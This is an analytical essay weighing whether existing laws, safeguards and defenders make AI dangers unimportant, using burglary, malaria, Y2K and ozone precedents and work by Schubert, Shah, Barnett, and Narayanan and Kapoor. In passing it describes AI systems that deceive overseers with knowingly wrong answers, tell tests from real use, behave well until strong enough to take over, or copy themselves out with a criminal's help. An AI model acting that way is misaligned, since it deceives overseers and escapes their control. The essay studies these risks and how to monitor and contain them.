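# The argument that existing constraints on bad actors make AI dangers unimportant

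## What the argument says and what it assumes

The argument from existing constraints is that a danger does not need attention because others are already preventing the harm. A constraint is anything that limits what an actor does, such as a law, a competitor, a cost, a physical difficulty or a technical barrier. Many constraints prevent harm by accident. For example, the price of laboratory equipment can deter an amateur poisoner. A safeguard is a constraint that somebody put in place to prevent a particular harm. A bad actor is a person, group or artificial intelligence (AI) system that would cause serious harm if nothing stopped it.

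Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that other people are already dealing with the dangers, so there is little need to worry about a disaster. The law already forbids fraud, hacking and making biological weapons. AI companies train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, and they watch for customers who try to get round the refusals. Police and security teams catch many of the people who try anyway.

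The same reasoning is easier to judge when applied to burglary. Suppose every household on a street locks its doors and burglars almost never get in. One resident concludes that burglary is not a problem there and stops locking her door. She is right that break-ins are rare, but they are rare because the residents, including her, have been locking their doors.

The history of burglary in England and Wales comes close to a test of her reasoning. Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues (2017), in *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis*, used a national crime survey to track household security from 1992 to 2011/12. The share of homes with window locks rose from a little under half to a peak of 87%. Between 1993 and 2011/12, the share of households burgled each year fell from 7% to 2.1%. Over roughly the same period, the risk for homes with no security devices rose from twice the average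 to nearly eight times the average. Multiplying these relative risks by the overall rates suggests that a home without security was about as exposed at the end as at the start, though this calculation is crude because the figures cover slightly different periods and kinds of burglary.

These comparisons were not randomised. Poorer households and tenants face more burglary and tend to have less security, so some of the contrast probably reflects who still lacked locks by 2011. That explanation fits less well with the survey's finding that forced entries fell by 77% between 1993 and 2006/07, from 31 to 7 per 1,000 households, while entries that needed no force, such as those through unlocked doors and open windows, stayed at 7 per 1,000.

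### Two readings

"Other people have this covered" can mean two things. In the causal reading, other people's efforts are limiting the harm. In the evidential reading, other people's inaction is a sign that the danger probably isn't real, because somebody would have acted by now if it were.

Evidential inferences are common and often sound. The philosopher Sandy Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. The friend was wrong, but a sports fan who fears that her team will trade its star player can reasonably take silence as a sign that no trade has happened yet. Reporters watch for trades and publish them within the hour, but they don't cover a slow fall in poverty that way.

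The authorities' inaction is stronger evidence of safety if they reliably act on real dangers. An observer might start with a 50% probability that a danger is real and assume that the authorities act needlessly on one harmless technology in ten. If they would act on nine real dangers in ten, their inaction lowers that probability to 10%. If they would act on only three in ten, their inaction lowers it only slightly, to about 44%.

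There is reason to doubt that the watchers are that reliable with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped guide, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. It also reports that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Anyone who expects people to act in time once a danger becomes visible has to account for both problems.

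The two readings also depend on opposite facts, since the causal reading requires that other people are acting against the danger and the evidential reading requires that they are not. If someone cites safeguards wherever they exist and the absence of alarm wherever they don't, no observation could count against their position. A milder combination is consistent, in which competent people looked at the danger, judged it modest and took modest steps, but it still requires some reason to think that they looked.

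### Three conclusions

People who accept the argument may conclude that the risk is low, that more effort would add little, or that they can ignore the danger. People conflate these claims in conversation, but each needs its own support.

Let *p* be the chance of harm without constraints, and *e* the share of that chance which the constraints remove. The remaining chance, or residual risk, is *p*(1 − *e*). If *p* is 10% and *e* is 95%, the residual risk is 0.5%. The claim that the risk is low is about that 0.5%. The claim that more effort would add little means that another hour or another pound would barely raise *e*, perhaps from 95% to 95.1%. This is a claim about marginal value, the good that one more unit of effort does beyond existing effort. Whether people may ignore the danger depends on what happens to *e* when the effort stops. If *e* falls to zero, the risk goes back to 10%.

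The burglary figures show how the last two differ. Tseloni and colleagues estimated that homes with window locks and strong door locks had a thirteenth of the burglary risk of homes with no security. For homes that also had outside lights on a sensor and indoor lights on a timer, the risk was about a forty-ninth. Beyond four devices, the extra benefit was negligible. A householder who already has all four can sensibly decline to buy a fifth, but the small benefit of a fifth is not a good reason to leave the door open.

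The size or likelihood of a risk also doesn't settle whether more effort to prevent it is worthwhile. If astronomers discovered a large asteroid a week before impact, the risk would be enormous, but more effort might achieve nothing. A house fire in any given year is unlikely, but a fresh battery for the smoke alarm is still worth buying.

### What changes when the subject is AI

In AI the harm can come from the user or from the system. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the approach of the AI company Google DeepMind to harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, and they sort the routes to such harm by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful end, as when a hacker gets its help to attack a power grid. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and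 users did not intend. Their example is a system that gives confident answers which survive human checking, although it knows them to be wrong. ("Knows" is a loose word here, and they say so: they count a bias that the system has merely absorbed in training.)

Two further categories involve no adversary. A mistake is harm that an AI system causes without realising it, for instance by overloading a transmission line that needed repair. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. A risk can fall into more than one category. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

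Misalignment has no counterpart in the burglary case. Most protections against dangerous tools keep them away from the wrong people, through licences, vetting or refusal of service. None of that helps when the tool itself is the bad actor. For that case, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and propose that the developer treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring its actions.

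Much of this work falls to the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the safety of such systems, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). These companies run many of the safeguards on which the argument relies, but they are also quickly making the systems more capable. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Bengio, who chaired the work, called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective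 safeguards in place "a critical challenge".

### The five premises of the causal reading

For the causal reading to support the conclusion that a danger needs no attention, five things have to be true:

1. The constraint is in force.
2. It covers the danger in question, including accidents and misaligned systems as well as malicious people.
3. It works against what the actor can do now and what the actor will soon be able to do.
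4. It would last if people stopped attending to it.
5. The residual risk is small for what is at stake.

Any one of them can fail while the other four hold, so they can also serve as a test of particular cases.

The argument assumes that existing constraints are in force. A suitable safeguard can be inactive, like a smoke alarm with no battery. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, a report by the US National Fire Protection Association, found that battery-powered alarms operated in 81% of the fires large enough to set them off, against 94% for alarms wired to the mains. Power problems were the most common reason for failure. Similarly, a law can be passed but not yet in effect. The California AI Transparency Act was due to take effect in January 2026, but the governor who signed SB 53 also signed a bill delaying it, as Latham & Watkins note, so it was not yet a constraint on AI that month.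 Company promises raise a related doubt. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, but according to Bengio and colleagues, most such measures remain voluntary.

**Coverage.** A company that vets its customers addresses part of misuse and none of misalignment. Work on one of these problems can also make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for alignment, meaning methods for getting AI systems to pursue the goals people give them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully serves its user will also serve a malicious one. They think the conflict is avoidable in principle.

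A law can cover more than malicious people. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control as well as help with weapons. Although this definition is broad, the same analysis calls the bill "very light-touch". Its main requirements, as summarized in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, are disclosure duties such as written safety frameworks and incident reports.

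**Present and future abilities.** A three-digit combination lock has 1,000 settings. A thief who tries one every five seconds needs up to 83 minutes to open it, which is long enough for someone to notice him. A motorised device that tries ten a second can open the same lock in at most 100 seconds.

Real protection can also lose its value for less clear reasons. In the English and Welsh survey, adding a burglar alarm to a home's other security devices was associated with more protection in the early 1990s but with less by 2008/09 to 2011/12. Tseloni and colleagues do not know why. Alarms may have come to signal a house worth robbing, or insurers' demands may have led to many poor alarms on the market. In either case, the alarms' record in the early 1990s was a poor guide to how well they worked later.

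Self-interest also constrains bad actors, and it too depends on what they can do. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, remarks that particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests. But she grants that incentives would probably keep a narrower range of characters in line among more capable beings, such as advanced AI systems. A person who needs an employer and fears the police has reasons to behave that would weaken for an actor that needed nobody and could not be caught. Grace's concession carries some weight because her essay is a list of holes in the case for AI catastrophe.

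**Durability.** Malaria has often come back after people relaxed their efforts to control it. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) collects 75 episodes, in 61 countries, in which the disease returned after control measures had reduced it. Researchers had attributed 68 of them at least partly to a weakened control programme. By the 1950s Swaziland had reduced malaria so far that it no longer seemed to be a public health problem. The programme's staff fell from 36 to seven by the end of the 1960s, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed. In Thailand, foreign donors phased out their help in 1970, after the share of blood tests that showed malaria had dropped to 1.7%. Six years later it was 8%.

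Most of these explanations are assertions by people close to the events, and only 45 of the 273 suggested causes had detailed analysis behind them. The mechanism is still well understood. Spraying holds malaria below the level that the local mosquitoes, climate and living conditions would otherwise support, and when spraying stops, the disease climbs back towards that level. Economic development or a changed environment can lower the level itself, and then a country may be able to stop spraying. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* adds that a return is not inevitable where a programme has cut transmission substantially or greatly improved access to treatment, provided the country maintains those gains. It therefore matters whether a constraint has changed the underlying conditions or only holds down the harm they would otherwise produce.

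How much the risk left by existing constraints matters depends on what is at stake. Suppose that locks and guards are in force, directed at the right threat, up to date and permanent, but still leave a one in 1,000 chance of theft each year. If they protect a £500 bicycle, the expected loss is 50 pence a year, which the owner can ignore, but it is 1,000 deaths a year if they protect a virus sample that a thief would release, killing a million people.

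Nobody can yet do that calculation for AI with much confidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards presumably lowered the risk, but nobody knows how high it was to begin with. Developers also use red teams, groups of specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and these can measure how hard it is to get a dangerous ability out of the system. Shah and colleagues write that more research is needed on how that difficulty translates into overall risk.

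## The view that people act in time once a danger is visible

Some people who think that today's constraints on AI are weak still expect them to be strong enough when they are needed. They reason that societies usually respond to a danger once they can see it, so a forecast that assumes present levels of effort will overstate the risk. In the formula *p*(1 − *e*), they expect *e* to rise as the danger grows. If they are right, the argument from existing constraints can hold even if a particular law or safeguard is inadequate today.

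### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert uses "sleepwalk bias" to name a mistake he thinks pessimists make: "too often we postulate that people will sleepwalk into a disaster". His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts of environmental collapse, and the year-2000 computer bug. He thinks that in most or all of these cases, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

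He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the forecaster would bet on, while a warning is what the forecaster thinks will happen unless somebody acts.

A warning about what will happen if nobody acts can differ greatly from a prediction of what will happen. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam has a 50% chance of failing if the city leaves it alone and a 5% chance if the city repairs it, and that the city is 90% likely to repair it. She would warn of a 50% chance of failure without repairs, but predict only a 9.5% chance overall (90% of 5%, plus 10% of 50%). If a newspaper prints the 50% as her prediction, she will look like an alarmist when the dam holds.

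Schubert notes that forecasters may have a reason to blur the difference between predicting disaster outright and predicting it "if no action is taken". The conditional warning has little force when everyone expects action, so the flat prediction may do more to prompt action. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, recommends giving separate forecasts for a weak response and a strong one.

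A comment on that essay adds that a forecaster can often find a figure that stays accurate after people have reacted to it. Suppose alarming forecasts prompt repairs, so that the true risk is 60% minus half the announced figure. If the forecaster announces 60%, the risk falls to 30%, and if she announces 20%, it falls to 50%. Only a forecast of 40% matches the resulting risk. If she announces that there is no risk, it stays at 60%.

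Schubert says that optimism can also defeat itself. He considers sleepwalk bias one reason to be somewhat less worried about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), but he allows that other reasons may outweigh it. He thinks it would be dangerous to let the idea reduce anyone's efforts, given the stakes and how few people were working on such risks.

Scott Adams, the cartoonist behind *Dilbert*, made the much stronger claim that people always find a way to avoid a disaster if they can see it approaching slowly. A commenter on Schubert's essay quotes this claim, which Adams called the "law of slow-moving disasters". Adams's examples are the famine that Thomas Malthus predicted, nuclear war, running out of oil and the collapse of the US economy under debt. Schubert declined to endorse the law, because he claims only that people expect sleepwalking more often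 than it happens.

Adams's examples are weak support for a law with no exceptions. Other commenters objected that Malthus forecast what would happen if population grew without limit, and that the Cold War ended in a way that surprised nearly everyone, so it is hardly a case of people seeing a disaster and avoiding it. Nuclear war is also a poor example because if a war had killed everybody, nobody would be left to record it as an exception.

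People sometimes have time to act and do not. One commenter mentioned the First World War, which diplomats failed to prevent during a crisis of more than a month, and the *Titanic*, whose crew had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Schubert replied that such cases bear on his claim only if people had wrongly expected somebody to act. Testing whether forecasters are too pessimistic on average would require a representative sample of past warnings and their outcomes. Schubert offers only examples, so his claim remains a plausible conjecture.

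### The same view applied to AI

In August 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley and later the lead author of the Google DeepMind safety approach. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he gave a rough guess of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, did nothing more to prevent it. He was uneasy about the number and said that nobody can predict the future.

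Shah's reasoning depends mostly on AI progress being gradual. If AI systems improve in small steps, they will probably fail in limited ways before they can fail in ways that end humanity. Researchers will notice the limited failures and correct the causes instead of patching the symptoms. He thought any route to extinction would almost certainly involve an AI system deceiving people, and he would be surprised if nobody had caught a less capable system doing so first. He also expected developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

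Shah's precedent was fairness, where someone noticed that AI systems treated people unfairly and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The precedent supports his claim that researchers notice problems and work on them, but it is weaker support for the claim that they will finish in time, because the fairness research did not have to be finished before the systems were used.

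He said that if an AI system went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70% or more, though he trusted that figure even less than the other. Historical studies of how people have handled new technologies could also change his mind.

Even on Shah's optimistic estimate, the remaining risk is large. A 10% chance of extinction corresponds to an expected 800 million deaths in a world of about eight billion people. The 90% figure also covers only AI systems that pursue goals contrary to human ones, so it leaves out misuse.

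Shah now leads work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, at Google DeepMind. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he still expected people to see many of the problems in advance. He does not think any argument shows that catastrophic misalignment is likely, but he thinks the arguments make it plausible enough "to justify a significant amount of effort into averting it", which is why he works on the problem.

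Matthew Barnett applied this view to society as a whole in November 2023, objecting to "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" in many stories about AI catastrophe. In one such story, a malicious person uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had already responded to that story, arguing that people understand oil spills but would be far more frightened by harm from a new and fast-improving technology.

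Barnett's evidence came from that year's events. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, the British government was hosting an international summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement naming extinction as a risk. All this happened while AI was still doing little harm and had barely affected the economy. Barnett inferred that concern would grow as the systems grew, and that governments would tighten their rules accordingly.

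As part of the argument, he gave a 60 to 90% chance that the US would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful AI models. His examples included testing a model in a realistic simulation and using a second model as a lie detector. He thought regulators might still write bad rules, and good rules might fail if alignment proved hard enough, so he advised people on where to direct their effort rather than concluding that they could relax.

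### The year-2000 bug and the ozone layer

Past successes are harder to interpret than Schubert's list suggests, because successful prevention makes a danger look as if it had never been serious (the preparedness paradox). People can also make the reverse mistake, crediting expensive precautions with preventing a disaster when the alarm was false.

The year-2000 bug, or Y2K, is the standard example. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s companies and governments checked and repaired their systems, at an estimated cost of $500 billion worldwide. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. According to figures from a conference of programme managers later that month, 80% of the recorded failures were insignificant and 4% caused significant interruptions to a service (Umpleby 2001, *Why the Century Date Change Occurred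 So Smoothly*).

The quiet New Year could mean either that the repairs worked or that the bug was never very dangerous. To tell which, we have to look at places that made few repairs. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that these places had hardly any trouble either. By his account, Eastern Europe had done little or nothing, and Italy had worked only on critical systems. He concludes that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems, but that most of the money was wasted and "fix on failure" would have been enough for most systems.

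Defenders of the Y2K repairs reply that poorer countries had fewer computers to fail. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* adds that people there were more used to coping when things broke, and extends the explanation to Russia. According to a Pentagon message described by Nextgov (1999), Russia's defence ministry skipped line-by-line checks of its code for lack of time. Umpleby writes that the automatic controls of some power stations in Russia and Ukraine did have the bug, and that staff ran the stations by hand. American and European organisations also helped engineers there repair essential equipment.

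Italy was rich and used computers widely, but its government appointed a Y2K coordinator only in late 1998, and he had no office, staff or budget for several months. When he began checking with the main utilities, they told him that they had already fixed the problem. Umpleby attributes this to multinational companies, which had been working with Italian utilities and suppliers for their own protection, though nobody had told the government. Countries that started late could also learn from the early starters which equipment was vulnerable and check only that.

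If Umpleby is right, Italy's quiet New Year depended partly on work that its government had neither paid for nor known about. Someone in Rome could have said correctly in 1999 that others were handling the problem, but it would not have followed that the work was unnecessary, or that Italy would have been just as safe if the multinationals had also left it to others.

Quiggin's second argument relies on timing rather than on a comparison between countries. Many organisations' financial year 2000 began during 1999, so some failures should have come early. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of them in 1999 and 65% from January 2000 onwards. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin reasons that the best estimate of the number to come was zero, even without further repairs.

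Many repairs were already complete, which weakens this inference. Umpleby notes that electricity and telecommunications, whose failure would have done the most damage, were repaired first. Their good record in 1999 may be partly due to those repairs. Quiggin answers that some organisations that got through the change safely in 1999 were poorly prepared, but he does not say how many of them ran critical systems.

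Small businesses are better evidence for Quiggin's side. Many had done little to prepare for Y2K, and US officials had worried about them, yet few reported trouble. The official US explanation was that firms don't report faults they fix quickly. Surveys before the new year had found that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches, nearly all unnoticed by the public. The official explanation largely supports Quiggin's point about small firms, since it implies they could cope with faults as they came.

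Both men had a stake in the answer. Quiggin had publicly doubted the scare before 2000, and Umpleby relied heavily on people who had run the repairs. Neither had a controlled comparison of similar organisations with and without repairs. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin says that hardly anybody has changed their mind and that governments never seriously evaluated their spending.

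The two sides partly agree about Y2K. A commenter on Quiggin's essay who had written laboratory software said his team had found faults that would have affected medical tests for patients across Queensland. Quiggin accepts that organisations had to fix critical systems that relied on correct dates, but he objects to the effort spent on everything else, down to checking microwave ovens. On this shared account, Y2K modestly supports Schubert's view, because people saw a real but limited danger and dealt with it, though probably at much greater expense than necessary.

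The ozone layer is a better example. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limited production of the gases, and they later tightened it to phase them out. Chemists could trace how chlorine from these gases destroyed ozone, so they could show the danger without comparing countries that acted with countries that didn't.

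In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh took the lack of public discussion about the ozone hole and acid rain as a sign that neither had ever been worth worrying about. Discussion had died down because governments had acted on both, which makes his argument another example of the preparedness paradox.

The ozone case supports Schubert's view better than Adams's law. In *Blindsided by Change*, Olson and Rejeski (2017) class ozone loss among the threats that emerged fairly rapidly. Most of the gravest environmental problems, such as climate change and the extinction of species, build up through small changes that people hardly notice. A Wilson Center report on such slow threats finds that they "seldom galvanize people to action", even when they get attention, and attributes this partly to brains that evolved to notice more immediate dangers. The slowness that Adams thought made a disaster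 avoidable does give people more time to act, but it may also make them feel less need to.

### Binding AI law since 2023

Barnett's forecast was about law, so legal developments since he wrote partly test it. His leading example was Biden's executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A president can revoke an executive order without the vote of Congress needed to repeal a statute.

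Nothing equivalent has replaced it at the federal level. According to TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation of AI. He also chose a voluntary scheme over an industry-wide mandate. Under the scheme, developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. Barnett had expected rules to become stricter as AI systems became more capable. Binding federal rules have instead become weaker since 2023, while the systems have become much more capable.

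Some states did adopt rules. California adopted the disclosure duties of SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Publishing a safety plan falls short of the tests for deception that Barnett described. It is also unclear whether a state law would satisfy a forecast about rules adopted "in the United States".

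The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

This record contradicts the assumption that humanity won't pay attention, since legislators on two continents passed binding rules before any AI catastrophe. It also counts against the idea that rules only accumulate. Barnett's forecast runs to 2035 and could still come true.

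### When people fail to act

After readers raised counterexamples, Schubert listed five circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may arrive too fast. It may be uncertain or hard to observe. It may be visible but less pressing than other concerns, especially to voters. Conflict may prevent cooperation, or each party may free-ride by leaving prevention to the others. Finally, the problem may be technically harder than people first thought.

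Hardly any of these applied to Y2K. Everyone knew the date, and an organisation that ignored the bug would suffer from its own failures, so it had little reason to leave the work to others. Umpleby reports that repairs usually cost less than 1% of a company's operating revenue, and fewer of the chips built into machinery turned out to be vulnerable than engineers had feared. Nearly all of these conditions are less favourable for AI.

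Bengio and colleagues described programming tasks that AI systems could complete, and these roughly tripled in length within a year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after its signing. At that rate, the length of the tasks that systems can complete could triple before the law applies to any of them. It could more than quadruple during the EU's 16-month postponement.

The comparison is rough, because the length of a programming task does not measure danger and a duty to report incidents does not go out of date when a model improves. A rule that prescribes particular tests is more likely to go out of date, because developers may need new tests by the time it applies. Shah's condition is also easier to meet than the legal timetable suggests, since he relies on researchers to correct problems as they arise, and they can move faster than legislatures. He needs no single step in ability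 to be so large that people cannot recover from the first serious failure.

Schubert himself named AGI as a possible example of a catastrophe people can't clearly see coming. Experts still disagree about whether such a catastrophe is coming. TVW quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, who says that building superintelligent AI with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". It also reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an AI takeover overblown. Warning signs have appeared, as Shah predicted, including models that broke into real companies during tests in 2026. But AI models are getting better at telling tests from real use, so the absence of a warning sign is less reassuring than it would be for a bridge or a chemical.

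Salience is the condition that AI meets best. Barnett was right that AI would attract attention early, and employees and leaders of AI companies have since raised concerns in public. It is less certain that this attention is enough to override other priorities. In TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks that proper regulation may have to wait for a serious incident, which he compares to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He believes that people are still in control and may manage the risks, but "it'll only work if we put a big effort into it".

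Conflict is a more serious obstacle. Trump has presented AI as a race that the US must win against China, and Hinton thinks that company leaders understand the risks but prefer the money. Shah argued in 2019 that even rivals should be careful, because an AI catastrophe would also destroy whoever caused it. Shah contrasted this with a nuclear stand-off, in which a country gains from being able to threaten its enemy with destruction.

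That answer works best when each rival believes that the danger is large and that its own restraint would reduce it. A developer that thinks the risk is 1% may accept it for a large enough prize, although everyone else bears the risk too. A developer that thinks the risk is 20% may still go ahead if it expects a less careful competitor to build the same system a few months later. In the second case, everyone can see the danger but still fails to act because stopping alone seems useless.

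It is too early to tell whether the technical problem is harder than people expect. Y2K engineers knew what a correct repair looked like and could test it by setting a computer's clock forward. Nobody has an equivalent test for an AI system more capable than its examiners. Shah says in the 80,000 Hours interview that current models' good behaviour is weak evidence about later ones, because his original worries were about systems whose reasoning people would struggle to follow.

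Shah also describes a difficulty for his own view. At some point AI systems may become strong enough to take over. A misaligned system that recognised this point could behave well until it got there, and then the small early failures researchers hoped to learn from would not occur. Shah accepts that safety techniques have to keep working past that point. He still expects researchers to make progress beforehand on the underlying problems, such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors.

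## The view that laws, markets and defenders already hold bad actors back

Shah and Barnett expect protection against AI dangers to improve as the dangers grow. Others think much of that protection already exists. They point to ordinary security measures such as spam filters and controls on dangerous materials, to courts and customers that punish careless companies, and to governments and large firms with far more computing power than any criminal.

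### Ordinary security

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case for ordinary security in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect its effects to take decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. That slowness does not protect people from criminals because, as the two acknowledge in a 2026 essay for the same institute, attackers do not need to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, or whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

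They think the main protection against misuse has to come downstream of the model, at the points where an attacker tries to use its output, because a model usually lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Someone who wants to break into a company might ask an AI model to collect public information about an employee and then write her a persuasive email. A marketing team could make the same requests, and only the attacker knows that the email is part of a plan to steal a password. Refusing to write persuasive emails would keep the model from helping some thieves, but it would also fail many honest customers.

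A phishing email still has to get past a mail filter, a browser that warns about suspicious websites, an operating system that limits what an intruder can reach, and an employee who may have had security training. These defences work in much the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that training a model to refuse harmful requests deters casual offenders, but they think determined ones can get round it very easily.

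Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. They expect financial controls and well-secured infrastructure to obstruct a misaligned AI system as well as a human criminal. They also expect companies to try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early. These trials do not answer Shah's worry about a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for it. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

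The best evidence for this view comes from computer security. The internet let worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, do billions of dollars of damage. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The remedy came from software makers rather than from restrictions on access to computers. They built safer browsers and operating systems, distributed repairs faster and paid outsiders to report flaws.

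Something similar happened with automated tools for finding software flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would send a program down each path in its code. Both have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them free. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these tools nevertheless became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. A company can run a fuzzer on its own software before release, when attackers can't yet test it.

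This history shows that defenders can absorb a powerful new tool if they also have it and can survive until they catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that government action might have reduced the harm. Companies could recover from lost sales and damaged files, but an engineered biological virus that upset the balance for a similar period could kill many people before defenders caught up.

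AI systems also do more than the older tools. A fuzzer finds a flaw, but somebody then has to work out how to exploit it. The AI models that broke into real companies during tests in 2026 carried out much more of the attack themselves. Defenders benefit too, because an AI system can write a fix, but a hospital still has to install it.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's effect on jobs but not of its dangers. As they describe his argument, AI, unlike earlier technologies, develops abilities its makers did not expect, so past patterns are a poor guide. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some AI products. Kapoor and Narayanan think such restrictions would be costly and hard to enforce. They would rather invest in resilience, the ability of a society or system to withstand and recover from harm, because it helps whatever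 the source of the harm.

Some of the proposed measures address Thompson's argument better than others. A hospital with good backups can recover from a kind of attack nobody predicted. Screening orders for dangerous genetic material is more limited, because somebody has to decide in advance what counts as dangerous.

### The physical steps of a biological attack

To make a biological weapon, an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as information. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen protection at these points, for instance by screening orders for synthetic genetic material, tracking who has access to dangerous substances and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. In their earlier essay, they argued that measures that work against bioterrorism in general will also work against bioterrorists who use AI.

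Existing constraints may stop most attacks, but more will still succeed if AI increases the number of attempts. Suppose ten people a year are willing and able to try, and controls on materials stop 99% of attempts. On average, one attack succeeds every ten years. If AI raises the number of attempts to 100 a year, the same controls let one attack succeed every year on average. Much therefore depends on how far AI can help untrained people become competent.

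Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, released in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work with either large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole process, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance.

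The results for individual tasks were less clear. The AI group did better on four of the five, with the largest gap in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

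The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into capable virologists, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference. So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate. It also leaves open how much AI helps trained biologists, and later models are considerably more capable. On the other hand, the participants had a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find.

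### A defence that still needs paying for

Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk as AI improves. They want these organisations to get the AI-assisted security testing that technology companies already use. They write that such efforts "are not automatic; they require investment and planning."

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have mostly not made that investment. They call the US record on resilience underwhelming, and attribute this partly to how many people have to cooperate. Congress would have to pass laws and fund the work, and several agencies would have to coordinate and warn local organisations quickly. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. *AI as Normal Technology*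 also repeats the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics.

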